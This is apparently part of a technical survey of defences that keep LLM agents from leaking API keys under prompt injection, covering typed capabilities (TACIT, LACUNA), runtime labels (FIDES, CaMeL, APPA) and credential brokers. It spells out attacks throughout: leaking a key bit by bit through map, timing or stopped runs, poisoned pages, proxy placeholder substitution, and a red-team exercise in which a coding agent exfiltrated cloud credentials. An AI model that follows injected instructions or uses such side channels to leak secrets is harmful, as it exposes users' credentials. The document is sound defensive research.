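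The argument holds only if the language has no loopholes. Odersky and colleagues require that a program cannot forge a capability, that every relevant effect needs one, and that a type can express the absence of capabilities. Ordinary Scala lets a program override a value's type or look up functions by name at run time, and either could hide a capability from the compiler. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's programs in a "safe mode" that forbids these features. Machine-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but there is still no proof that safe mode provides its guarantees.

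The agent also needs to see results. TACIT has two output channels, one that goes back into the model's context and one that goes only to the user's terminal. Ordinary values appear the same on both. When a program prints a wrapped value, the model receives Classified(\*\*\*\*) and the user sees the content. Values stay wrapped between turns, so a summary made in one turn is still wrapped when the agent measures its length in the next. If a task requires interpreting secret text, the program can pass the text to a separate, trusted model, whose answer comes back wrapped.

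TACIT treats the main model, its programs and everything it reads as possible attackers. The trusted parts are the compiler, the library of capabilities, the system that runs the checked programs and the separate model. The person at the terminal must also be trusted, because the second channel shows that person the secrets. TACIT would not have stopped the attacker who prompted METR's agents directly through a web page, if that page had displayed the second channel.

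For the deployment agent, a developer could declare the configuration's region, version and timeout as plain values and its key as Classified[String], and could write a deploy function that takes the wrapped key and returns a plain error code. The plan from the start of this section would then pass. But this interface has a flaw, because the agent may transform the key before using it:

```
deploy(key.map(k => if k.startsWith("0") then k else "wrong"))
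```

The function inside map is pure, so the compiler accepts the line. If the hosting company's server rejects the key, the agent learns that the key doesn't start with 0. With enough such calls, the agent could work out the whole key one character at a time. The developer can prevent this by giving the key its own type without map, so that deploy can receive only the original key. Odersky and colleagues leave rules for declassification to future work, and this example suggests that keeping a key secret depends heavily on them.

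### Results with wrapped and unwrapped secrets

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a secret folder that held API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injected instructions, for 120 trials. The injections included false system messages, claims that the secrets were only test data, and ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets openly or while posing as someone with authority. Each of two models ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain strings.

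| Model | Leaks, wrapped | Leaks, plain | Tasks completed, wrapped | Tasks completed, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The completion rates cover only the 120 trials with an ordinary task. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection but leaked secrets to two users who pretended to have authority, and MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials with a dishonest user. With the wrapper, the difference between the models disappeared, as it should if the protection does not depend on the model.

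The trials counted a leak when secret content appeared in the agent's output. They would not have caught a one-bit leak through timing, and none of the attacks the paper describes tried that. The counts of zero leaks mainly confirm that the software behaves as its types guarantee. The argument from the types is stronger evidence than 131 trials could be.

A second set of tests measured whether writing typed programs makes agents less capable. τ²-bench simulates customer service tasks, such as changing flights or handling returns. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved.

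| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |

TACIT was slightly ahead everywhere except on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. There, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls, a difference of five bugs. Odersky and colleagues suspect this is because coding relies on shell commands, which are awkward to express through typed functions.

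In another test, on AgentDojo with two models, one of about 1,900 injections succeeded against TACIT. The user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. No secret leaked, and the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user.

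### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

A plan can branch only on conditions that the model included when writing it. Suppose the remedy for the error code depends on the server's region, and the documentation links to a separate page for each region. The model could not have put those links in the plan. ACE and SPA do not let the model plan again within a request. SPA's separate model can extract a link from the page, but the plan must already contain a step that uses it.

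TACIT's agent submits one short program at a time and reads the public results before writing the next, rather than writing a complete plan in advance. A poisoned page can therefore influence the next program, and the agent may post a foolish comment if it has the capability to post. But the program still has to pass the compiler, and the key is still in its wrapper. The guarantee covers every program the compiler accepts, much as the JavaScript analysis by Taly and colleagues covered every program an advertiser might write.

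Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a program contain gaps for the model to fill during the run. In the deployment task, such a program could include these lines:

```
val page = fetch_page(docs + code)
val fix: String = agent("Find the remedy for this error: " + page)
```

When the program reaches `agent`, the model receives the request, the surrounding code and the type of result the gap requires, here a string. It writes code for the gap, and the compiler checks that code as if a programmer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables and tools available at that point. If the developer places the gap where no capability for posting is available, the page cannot cause a post, whatever instructions it contains. The new code may fetch the page for the right region and may contain further gaps.

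The compiler accepts or rejects each piece as a whole. If the last line fails the check, the first line does not run either, so a rejected piece cannot leave a task half done. The model then receives the error messages and tries again.

Gaps are also useful inside the wrapper. The agent writes the function for map before anyone has looked at the secret, so the agent cannot tailor it to the secret's content. In LACUNA, the function can include a gap for a trusted local model, which reads the content and fills the gap with code that suits it. This code must also be pure, so it cannot send the content anywhere.

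Because of this flexibility, no one has the complete program before the run starts, so no one can list all of its calls in advance or show them to the user for approval. A developer must instead decide, for each gap, which capabilities the code there may use. Zhao and colleagues point out that the protection depends on how strictly the developer limits those capabilities. In their AgentDojo tests, 8 of about 1,900 injections succeeded, compared with one for TACIT. They note that the compiler cannot stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs.

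LACUNA also reduced performance more. On 392 tasks from τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is a loss of 14 percentage points, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls, and on the telecom tasks the compiler rejected 89% of its code. Because rejected code never runs, a model that is weak at programming is as safe as a stronger one, but it gets much less done.

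### Timing, endless loops and errors

A pure function cannot send a message, but it can take a long time:

```
key.map(k => if k.startsWith("0") then slow(k) else k)
```

If the agent can tell how long the call took, it learns whether the key starts with 0. An endless loop in place of `slow` would reveal the same thing, because the run would visibly hang. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantee and describe the loss as a single bit. But an agent can submit many programs in a session and learn another bit from each, which matters in a system that treats its model as a possible attacker. The host program could return every result after the same fixed delay and end the session if a call overran. This would slow the agent down, and an overrun would still reveal a bit, but only one per session.

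Errors can also leak secrets. A function could divide by zero when the key starts with 0, and the failure would be visible outside map. Forbidding exceptions is impractical because almost any operation can run out of memory. TACIT instead uses Try, a standard Scala class that runs a piece of code and stores either its result or its exception as an ordinary value, which TACIT can then wrap.

In *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) found that earlier capture checking gave Try a type that wrongly described the stored value as pure. Retrieving the result may throw the stored exception again, which is an effect. They corrected the type so that the value keeps the original code's capabilities that affect control flow, and they supported the new rules with a machine-checked proof. They do not report that the mistake let a secret out of TACIT, but it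 is the same sort of mistake that Lang and Stilkerich found in escape analysis, where a wrong summary made an unsafe program look safe.

### Shell commands and the cost of typed interfaces

Capture checking does not cover other programs that the agent's program starts, such as shell commands, because the compiler does not check their code. Such a command may read the secret folder directly and send the contents over the network. TACIT lets the developer restrict the agent to a list of commands, and Odersky and colleagues advise adding a sandbox where security is critical.

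Even a short list of safe commands can be risky. The examples given include sbt, a build tool for Scala. Like other build tools, sbt runs code from the project's files, so an agent that is allowed to edit those files can make it run anything. Cline's agent had a similar weakness in its install command. A developer can leave shell commands out of an agent that only answers customers, but a coding agent can hardly work without them, so its guarantee depends mostly on the sandbox.

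Someone also has to write the typed interfaces. The shared part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, which its developers wrote once for all agents. Each of the two customer-service domains needed a few hundred more lines, about as many as the tool descriptions they replaced. Models can draft these interfaces from existing descriptions, and a person can review them before the agent starts. Checking the programs added little overhead in the τ²-bench tests, where the compiler took less than a second per program and between 0.3% and 8% of the programs needed a second attempt.

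Tool declarations are likely to be harder to review than to write. A developer might declare the summarising tool as a pure function from text to text, even though the service behind it keeps a copy of everything it receives. The compiler would then let the agent call the tool inside map with the key as input.

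## The view that labels should be tracked while the agent runs

A checker that reads a plan in advance has to allow for every branch, including those the run will never take. It also lacks facts that emerge later, such as who can open a shared file when the agent writes to it. A host program that checks each tool call just before running it has neither problem. It has a complete record of the calls made so far and the exact arguments of the next one. If the deployment agent has not read the configuration on this run, it can post any comment, even if a different web page might have led it to read the configuration first.

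The model doesn't have to write a plan either, so it can work in the ordinary loop and choose each step after reading the last result. However, the host program must use labels to track which data may have influenced each argument.

### Labels in FIDES

FIDES is the system that Costa and colleagues built to do this. Every message, tool result and argument has a label with two parts. The first is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the second is L for public or H for secret. The join of two labels, written ⊔, keeps the more restrictive value of each part:

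(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

Labels spread by two rules:

label(model output) = the join of the labels of everything in the model's input

label(tool result) = label(call) ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ labels of any stored data the tool may read

The first rule is the earlier worst-case assumption about the model, applied only to what the model has actually read on this run.

Before each call, the host program checks a policy. The two basic rules are:

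- **Trusted action.** A call with consequences may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** An argument may go out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the argument.

The second rule alone does not stop a prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent cannot send data to anyone the label excludes. A developer can also relax the first rule for a single argument, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting untrusted text in the message.

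With only these rules, the deployment agent would get stuck as soon as the key entered its context. FIDES therefore hides data in variables. When part of a tool result would raise the label of the context, the host program stores that part and shows the model only a name for it. The model can use the name as an argument. Just before the policy check, the host program replaces the name with the stored value, which keeps its own label.

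Sometimes the next step depends on hidden data. The model can then open a variable with a tool called inspect, which adds both the content and its label to the context. It can also call query_llm, which puts a question about the variable to a separate model that has no tools. The host program can enforce a fixed format for the answer by restricting which words the separate model may generate. FIDES adds the format, or type, to the label so that policies can take it into account, and orders types by how much information they can carry:

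yes/no ⊑ one item from a list ⊑ free text

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if a recent email requests a meeting. The separate model answers yes or no, and the main model reads only that one bit. A second query copies the date and the names into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading its contents.

### The deployment task with labels

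Suppose the developer labels the key (T, H) and the other settings (T, L), trusts the hosting company's replies, and treats web pages as untrusted. Only deploy may receive secret data. The policy also declassifies any answer that is one of the hosting company's 32 error codes.

| Step | Labels at the check | Result | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. read_config() | Call (T, L) | Region, version and timeout (T, L) stay visible; the key (T, H) goes into #key | (T, L) |
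| 2. deploy(#key) | Call (T, L); #key (T, H) | The reply (T, H) goes into #reply | (T, L) |
| 3. query_llm("Which error code?", #reply) | Call (T, L); #reply (T, H) | The code starts as (T, H), one of 32; the policy makes it (T, L) and it goes into #code | (T, L) |
| 4. inspect(#code) | Call (T, L) | The code becomes visible | (T, L) |
| 5. fetch_page(docs + code) | Call and address (T, L) | The page (U, L) goes into #page | (T, L) |
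| 6. post_comment("Error 17 on runtime 3.8") | Call and text (T, L) | A confirmation (T, L) | (T, L) |
| 7. inspect(#page) | Call (T, L) | The page becomes visible | (U, L) |
| 8. Final answer | Answer (U, L) | The user reads it | Run ends |

The host program allows every step. Without variables, the context would have been (T, H) from step 1 on, and the host program would have refused the web page, the comment and the final answer.

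If someone has poisoned the page, the model reads the injected instruction at step 7. If it then outputs post_comment(#key), the host program blocks the call because the context is now untrusted, and also because #key is secret. The model cannot get around the check by writing the key backwards, since it has never read the key. If it had opened #key, the context would have become secret and the host program would have blocked any comment.

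The order of the steps matters because if the model had opened the page before posting the comment, the host program would have refused it as untrusted. A developer who cares only about protecting the key could drop the trusted-action rule for post_comment and accept that a poisoned page may cause a foolish comment.

The run also depends on the declassification in step 3, because the agent could not have looked up the error without it. The guarantee is explicit secrecy, so an outsider may still learn something by seeing which calls the agent makes.

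### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on the 97 ordinary tasks of AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. They compared it with a basic planner that tracks labels but hides nothing. The figures below are for GPT-4o, and the task rates are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. The figures exclude injections that AgentDojo counted as successful but Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.

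| Planner | Successful injections, policies off | Successful injections, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

Turning on the policies halved the number of tasks the basic planner completed and lowered FIDES's completion rate by about 11 percentage points. Hiding data also hurt performance, because GPT-4o often confused the variable names or failed to query a variable when it needed to. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, handled variables better. With o1, FIDES's completion rate was 6.3 points below the basic planner's when the policies were off and 16 points above it when they were on.

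Some of the remaining failures were deliberate. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The policy blocks the payment because the file is untrusted and the policy cannot distinguish a real bill from an attacker's.

These results are weaker evidence about secrets than about injections. The tested version created variables only for untrusted data and left secrecy to the policy checks. It also did not restrict the form of the separate model's answers. The run in the table above therefore follows the published design. Nobody has measured how many tasks the agent would still complete if FIDES also hid secrets.

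Both models are also old. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, obeyed none of AgentDojo's injections in 160 office-work trials, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Zero successful attacks on this benchmark would now be weak evidence that a defence works.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan with labels on its data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines run-time labels with a plan written in advance. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. That design gives tools to a privileged model that never reads untrusted text, and uses a quarantined model without tools to read it.

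Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that CaMeL's developers found in his design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The agent then runs the plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

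CaMeL adds labels to prevent this. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter runs line by line. For each value, the interpreter records where it came from and who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything computed from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a policy. CaMeL's developers call the labels "capabilities", but they are attached to data, whereas capabilities in TACIT belong to code and permit effects. Odersky and colleagues draw the same distinction.

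| Settled before the run | Settled during the run |
|---|---|
| Which tools the program may call, and in what order on each path | Which path the program takes |
| Which variable supplies each argument | The value of the argument and its labels |
| The policy for each tool | Whether a particular call satisfies the policy |

The faulty deployment plan from the previous section shows how tracking labels at run time differs from checking a plan in advance. The static checker rejected that plan because one of its lines posts the key in a comment if the deployment fails. CaMeL would start running the plan, and if the deployment succeeded, the program would finish without reaching that line. If the deployment failed, CaMeL would fetch the documentation and summarise it before blocking the comment. The key would be safe in both cases, but in the second the user would get no answer, because the line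 that sends the answer comes after the one that posts the comment.

Untrusted data can still affect which path in the plan the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents' plans had to cover many situations in advance, with about 40 branches each, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. An attacker could put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent would then follow its planned steps for closing such notices and click through to the attacker's website, even though the attacker had added no step to the plan.

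In the passage Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later runs support this for attacks but not for ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97. Another 22 failed because the model wrote a plan that did not do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent that lets its secondary models call tools, subject to label checks, completed about twice as many of the 21 Slack tasks as CaMeL did with policies on. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL on GPT-4o used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output on the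 median task as an agent with no defence.

### Tasks that stall as labels accumulate

Under the basic rules, labels only become more restrictive. Kravchenko and colleagues give a short proof that reading more data never lets an agent send a message to someone it couldn't message before. Let R be the set of people who may read everything in the context. When a tool returns data with readers R′, the new set is R ∩ R′. This is a subset of R, so anyone outside R stays outside it. Trust behaves the same way, since the context is only as trusted as its least trusted part.

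In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep. They simulated several agents working together, without using a language model, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced secret data or ran under a secret label. The simulated tasks were random networks of up to 20 calls, and any agent that received or relayed secret data kept the secret label from then on.

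The share depended on how the agents were arranged. When 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, it was about 5 percentage points higher if all messages passed through a central coordinator than if the agents could contact each other directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the share. But some of the loss remained even in the best arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. Another approach is to narrow the label of a model's answer to the inputs that shaped it. In one test in *Sightline* (2026), this removed half of the excess labels but missed some real flows.

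APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, keeps the strict rules and adds ways to continue after a refusal. When the host program refuses a call, it searches for steps that would make the call acceptable and offers them to the model. There are four kinds:

- The agent first completes a missing step, such as logging a legal check before it sends out contract terms.
- An authority, which may be a person or a program, approves that one call.
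- A trusted program removes the sensitive part of the data or works out a label that was missing.
- The agent does the restricted work in a child branch, a temporary copy of its context.

An approval covers only the exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so the next message needs its own approval. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, uses a similar rule for sensitive data, in which a person's permission applies to one payload and one recipient and expires after use. Limiting approval to one call prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless message and then using it to send a different one. But it adds to the approval requests, which people may stop reading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to planners that use labels when choosing steps and so need fewer approvals.

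For the deployment agent, a child branch would serve the same purpose as the earlier design, which discarded the whole context after a failed deployment. The agent starts the child before reading the configuration and limits the child's answer to an error code and a runtime version, each from a fixed list. The parent never reads the key, so it can still use its public tools.

The child has to start with the parent's label. If it started with a clean one, a parent that had read a secret could pass the secret to the child and have the child send it out. Limiting the child's answer to a fixed form doesn't make it public. The developer still has to decide that an error code and a version are safe to release. A hijacked child could also choose a false code from the list.

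APPA also checks calls that read and send data in one step. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to a lawyer. APPA adds the label of the data the tool is about to read before it checks the recipient. A monitor that checked only the current context would allow the call, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on 20 office scenarios of their own, which they designed so that the agent still had work to do after reading restricted data. AgentDojo's tasks mostly end at that point, so they show little of this problem. APPA completed 88% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the model, and none of the attacks succeeded in 600 trials. With the protection off, the agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of trials. The team then removed parts of APPA from the agent that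 used GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Version | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.0% | 0 |
| Without child branches | 56.5% | 0 |
| Without suggested remedies | 35.0% | 0 |

All three versions blocked every attack, so the recovery steps account for the whole difference in completed tasks. This is good evidence that an agent can avoid stalling when someone has prepared the remedies in advance, but weaker evidence for agents in general, because the same team wrote the scenarios, policies and remedies.

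On AgentThreatBench, which other researchers wrote, APPA completed 64% to 77% of the tasks, compared with 83% to 98% for an unprotected agent. Again, no attack succeeded in any of the 720 trials. Kravchenko and colleagues also report that APPA did much better than FIDES on their own scenarios. But the policies they wrote for FIDES left out several of the rules that those scenarios tested, so the result reflects the policies more than the two designs.

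### What a run-time check cannot promise

A static check can reject a bad plan before the agent acts on it. A run-time check finds the problem only when the agent reaches the forbidden call, possibly after an hour of work and with the task half done. For example, an agent replacing an API key might cancel the old key before the host program refuses to let it install the new one. This would keep the secret safe but take the service down. APPA's child branches do not solve this, because discarding a child's context does not undo what the child did in the outside world.

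Some rules require that something eventually happen, such as Nikolaou and colleagues' example of a security team's rule that any incident ticket the agent opens must be resolved or passed on. If the agent stops working on the ticket, a monitor that checks one call at a time has no call to refuse. CaMeLoT checks such rules before the run. It translates CaMeL's plan into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker examines every path through those states for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes that path to the language model, which can then write a better plan. In a test with seven faulty plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL could not express, so the test illustrates the difference between the systems but doesn't show how often it matters.

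Stopping a run can also reveal something about the secret, as in this plan:

```
1  config = read_config()
2  if config.key starts with "0":
3      post_comment(config.key)
4  post_comment("Check finished")
```

The host program refuses line 3 and stops the run. Anyone watching the issue page can then tell from the missing comment that the key starts with 0. Labelling the condition as secret doesn't help, because the run still stops only for some keys. If the host program skipped the call and continued, the last comment would appear every time, but the agent might behave differently after learning of the refusal. The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, so that no explanation can leak protected records, but that choice may still carry one bit. A static checker would reject the agent's plan before reading the key, so it would refuse for every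 key.

### How much of this a static check could recover

Those who favour run-time checks can reply that a static check does not guarantee a finished task either. It can show that every path in a plan reaches the last step, but a tool may still fail, and the model may not write an acceptable plan, as often happened in Girrens and Wang's tests. After a run-time refusal, the agent can still try something else, and FIDES reports each refusal to the model so that it can do so.

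The leak from stopped runs is also small enough to control. Suppose the host program replaces the key after the third stop, and an outsider can see only whether each run stopped. Over 1,000 runs, the number of different patterns the outsider could see is at most

C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + C(1000, 2) + C(1000, 3) = 166,667,501

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. That is about 27 bits, which leaves roughly 100 bits of a 128-bit key unknown. The same limit would not protect a one-bit secret.

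Some rules need a run-time check. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to move CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies on trusted data to the planning stage and succeeded with 22. The other six depended on facts that are only available during the run. Rules about who may read a piece of data were even harder to move, because the list of readers often comes with the data, and CaMeLoT leaves most of these rules to CaMeL. An API key is an easier case than a shared document, since the developer knows before the run that only `deploy` may receive it.

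The two kinds of check can therefore work together. A static check can reject plans that would send the key to the wrong tool before the agent has done anything that needs undoing. Run-time labels can handle shared files, changing lists of readers, and steps that the agent chooses only after reading something. When CaMeL and CaMeLoT ran the same 97 tasks, both blocked 17, and CaMeLoT did so before the agent had called any tools.

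## The view that the model should never see the secret

The deployment agent does not need to know its API key, as long as the hosting company receives the key along with the build. The developer can instead give the model a handle, a name such as deploy-key that stands for the key. The model puts this name in its tool call, and the host program attaches the real key when it sends the request.

Unlike the key, the name deploy-key is useless outside the host program. The model can write the name backwards or publish it without revealing anything about the key. The key stays in an object in ordinary code, so the program again has to confine a reference, and escape analysis can check whether that reference ever reaches the model.

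Whaley and Rinard's set e(key) contains the unanalysed calls that may have received the key. In the basic loop, these include the call to the model. If the context holds a handle instead of the key, nothing in the context leads to the key, so the call to the model is no longer in e(key). The analysis then needs no assumption about how the model chooses its next action.

### The deployment task with a handle

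A credential broker is a program that holds secrets and makes requests for other programs that may not read them. The deployment agent's broker could look like this:

```
broker(name, build):
    if name != "deploy-key":
        return "unknown name"
    request = new Request("https://api.host.example/deploy", build)
    request.header = deploy_key.text
    reply = send(request)
    if reply.code in published_codes:
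        return reply.code
    return "other"
```

The tool read_config now returns the region, the runtime version, the timeout and the name deploy-key. The harmless run works as before in the ordinary loop, and the developer needs no advance plan, labels or discarded context. If someone has poisoned the wiki, the model may still post the whole configuration, but the public sees only the key's name.

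This also stops nearly all implicit flows. If the operator swapped the key for another working key, the model would receive the same text, so its choices could not depend on which key it was. Timing aside, the model can learn only whether the key works. TACIT's Classified wrapper and the variables in FIDES hide secrets in a similar way, but unlike the broker, TACIT lets a program compute with a wrapped value and FIDES lets an agent open a variable.

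Escape analysis follows the object that holds the key, and the fifth line of the broker copies the key's characters out of that object. The developer therefore has more to prove about the host program:

- No other route leads into the context. The agent's tools must not be able to read the key from a file, an environment variable or a log.
- Only the broker reads the key's characters, and it sends them only to the hosting company. The model supplies the build but cannot change the address. If the server redirects the request elsewhere, the broker must drop the key.
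- Error messages leave out the request's header. Exceptions were an escape route in Java too, and an agent's host program often appends error text to the context.
- The reply does not contain the key. Here the broker returns only a published code or the word "other".
- Code that the model writes or runs cannot read the broker's memory or change its program, so the broker should run on a separate machine or in a separate protected process.

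Most of these questions concern a few dozen lines of ordinary code, which Denning and Denning's rules could check. The last one depends on the operating system. The shared cache in the Cline case was a weakness of this kind.

### Brokers in practice

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agents, which ran the model's code in the same container (an isolated environment for programs) as the credentials. To expose the credentials, an injected instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but Anthropic argues that relying on them means assuming there are things a model cannot do with a limited credential, an assumption that may fail as models improve. Anthropic instead moved the credentials out of the container. When the agent calls an outside service, a proxy (a program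 that relays network requests) fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call.

The same post describes a different method for Git. A setup step uses the token to copy the repository and connects the copy to the original, so the agent can upload changes without handling the token. Ordinary Git can store such a token in a settings file that any program in the container can read, so a proof would have to cover where the setup step leaves the token.

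Many command-line programs expect a key in an environment variable. OpenAI puts a placeholder there, and a proxy replaces it with the real key in encrypted requests to hosts the developer has listed by exact name. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes the same arrangement. The guarantee depends on the list of hosts. Under Anthropic's "unrestricted" setting, the proxy inserts the key for any host the agent may contact.

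Docker's *Manage credentials* covers agents that run on a user's own computer. The real key stays outside the sandbox, usually in the operating system's password store, and the agent's environment contains a dummy value. One option passes real login tokens into the sandbox instead, so an analysis has to include the settings as well as the code.

A placeholder does not work when a program has to compute with the key, for example to sign a request. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and offer the signing operation as a tool, which lets the agent request a signature without being able to copy the key. Docker does the same for SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other machines.

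Keys also get into the context because users paste them into the chat. An agent built with OpenClaw can instead request a key by name, and the user types it into a masked field that writes straight to the store. Companies also store keys insecurely. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found keys in shell start-up files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. The response was to put a broker beside each agent, which also limits where requests may go, how large they may be and how often the agent may send them.

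OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, also recommends handling privileged functions in code rather than exposing tokens to the model, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). OWASP's list of risks for MCP, the common standard for connecting models to tools, includes long-lived tokens and secrets that remain in a model's memory or in protocol logs.

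Brokers can also issue short-lived tokens. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a person's login produces the first token, and an agent that delegates work exchanges its token for another with the same or fewer rights. The broker signs each token with its own secret, so an agent can add restrictions but not remove them. Each token works only for the agent that received it. The broker, about 160 lines of Python, blocked four attacks that succeeded without it, including token theft and the takeover of a helper agent.

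### How often agents expose keys

The largest measurement concerns skills, packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a public marketplace on 12 February 2026. They used keyword searches and code analysis to reduce these to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with fake keys, three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected attack. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously.

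They found that 520 skills (3.1% of the sample) exposed or stole credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The careless skills contained 1,371 faults, 1,007 of which came from printing or logging sensitive values. For example, a developer might print a token while testing and forget to delete the line. The printed token does little harm on the developer's own screen, but agent software usually appends printed output to the model's context. The true share of faulty skills may be higher, because the team ran only skills that its first filters had selected.

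A broker would make most of these faults harmless. The forgotten line would print a placeholder, and a malicious skill that searched the environment for keys would steal only placeholders. A broker would not protect the keys that developers typed directly into the code of 107 skills. Even after developers removed such keys, Chen and colleagues found them in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

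Keeping a secret away from a model is safer than relying on the model to behave well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Anthropic's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included a step to read a file of cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The model did this in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

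On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker that their employer, Corvic, sells. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, although none of their checks found the key in the environment variables, files or request headers that the agent's code could read. The broker also withheld the key from two unrelated services and from three that return whatever headers they receive. All 16 checks passed, but that is a small number, and the team did not test redirects or an approved service controlled by an attacker.

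### Using a handle for the wrong purpose

A broker keeps the key secret but does not control what the agent does with it. The poisoned wiki page could tell the model to deploy an altered build, and the broker would attach the key. The hosting company would then publish the attacker's version, even though the key had never escaped. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats, each out of 25, before and after adding a broker. The threat from secrets that users paste into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the threat from keys with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's own judgement, but the reason for the small drop is clear, because hiding a key does not reduce its permissions.

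A handle can expose the key if the proxy replaces the handle in the wrong place. Docker normally writes the key into the authorisation header, but it has an experimental mode for services that expect the key elsewhere. In that mode, the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to an approved host. Suppose the same host also runs the public issue page. An attacker could inject an instruction for the model to post a comment containing the placeholder, and the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key. The proof must therefore cover the key's position in the request as well as the request's destination.

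Other private data can leave through an approved host while the key stays safe. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in which a file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The model read other files in the user's folder and used that key to upload them to Anthropic's service. The proxy allowed the upload because the agent needs that service to work. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only the session's own token. It also notes that well-tested isolation software held up throughout, while its custom proxy failed. This is a reason for caution when a guarantee depends on a newly written broker.

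### Services that return the key

A service can send the key back in its reply. In an example from OpenAI's guide to running shell commands, the proxy attaches a test key to a request for httpbin.org/headers, a page that returns the headers it receives. The model is then prompted to report the result. The guide says that secret values do not appear in the model's context, but it does not describe any filter on replies. Without one, the page would return the test key to the model. The guide's Java version avoids this risk by discarding the reply and keeping only a status code.

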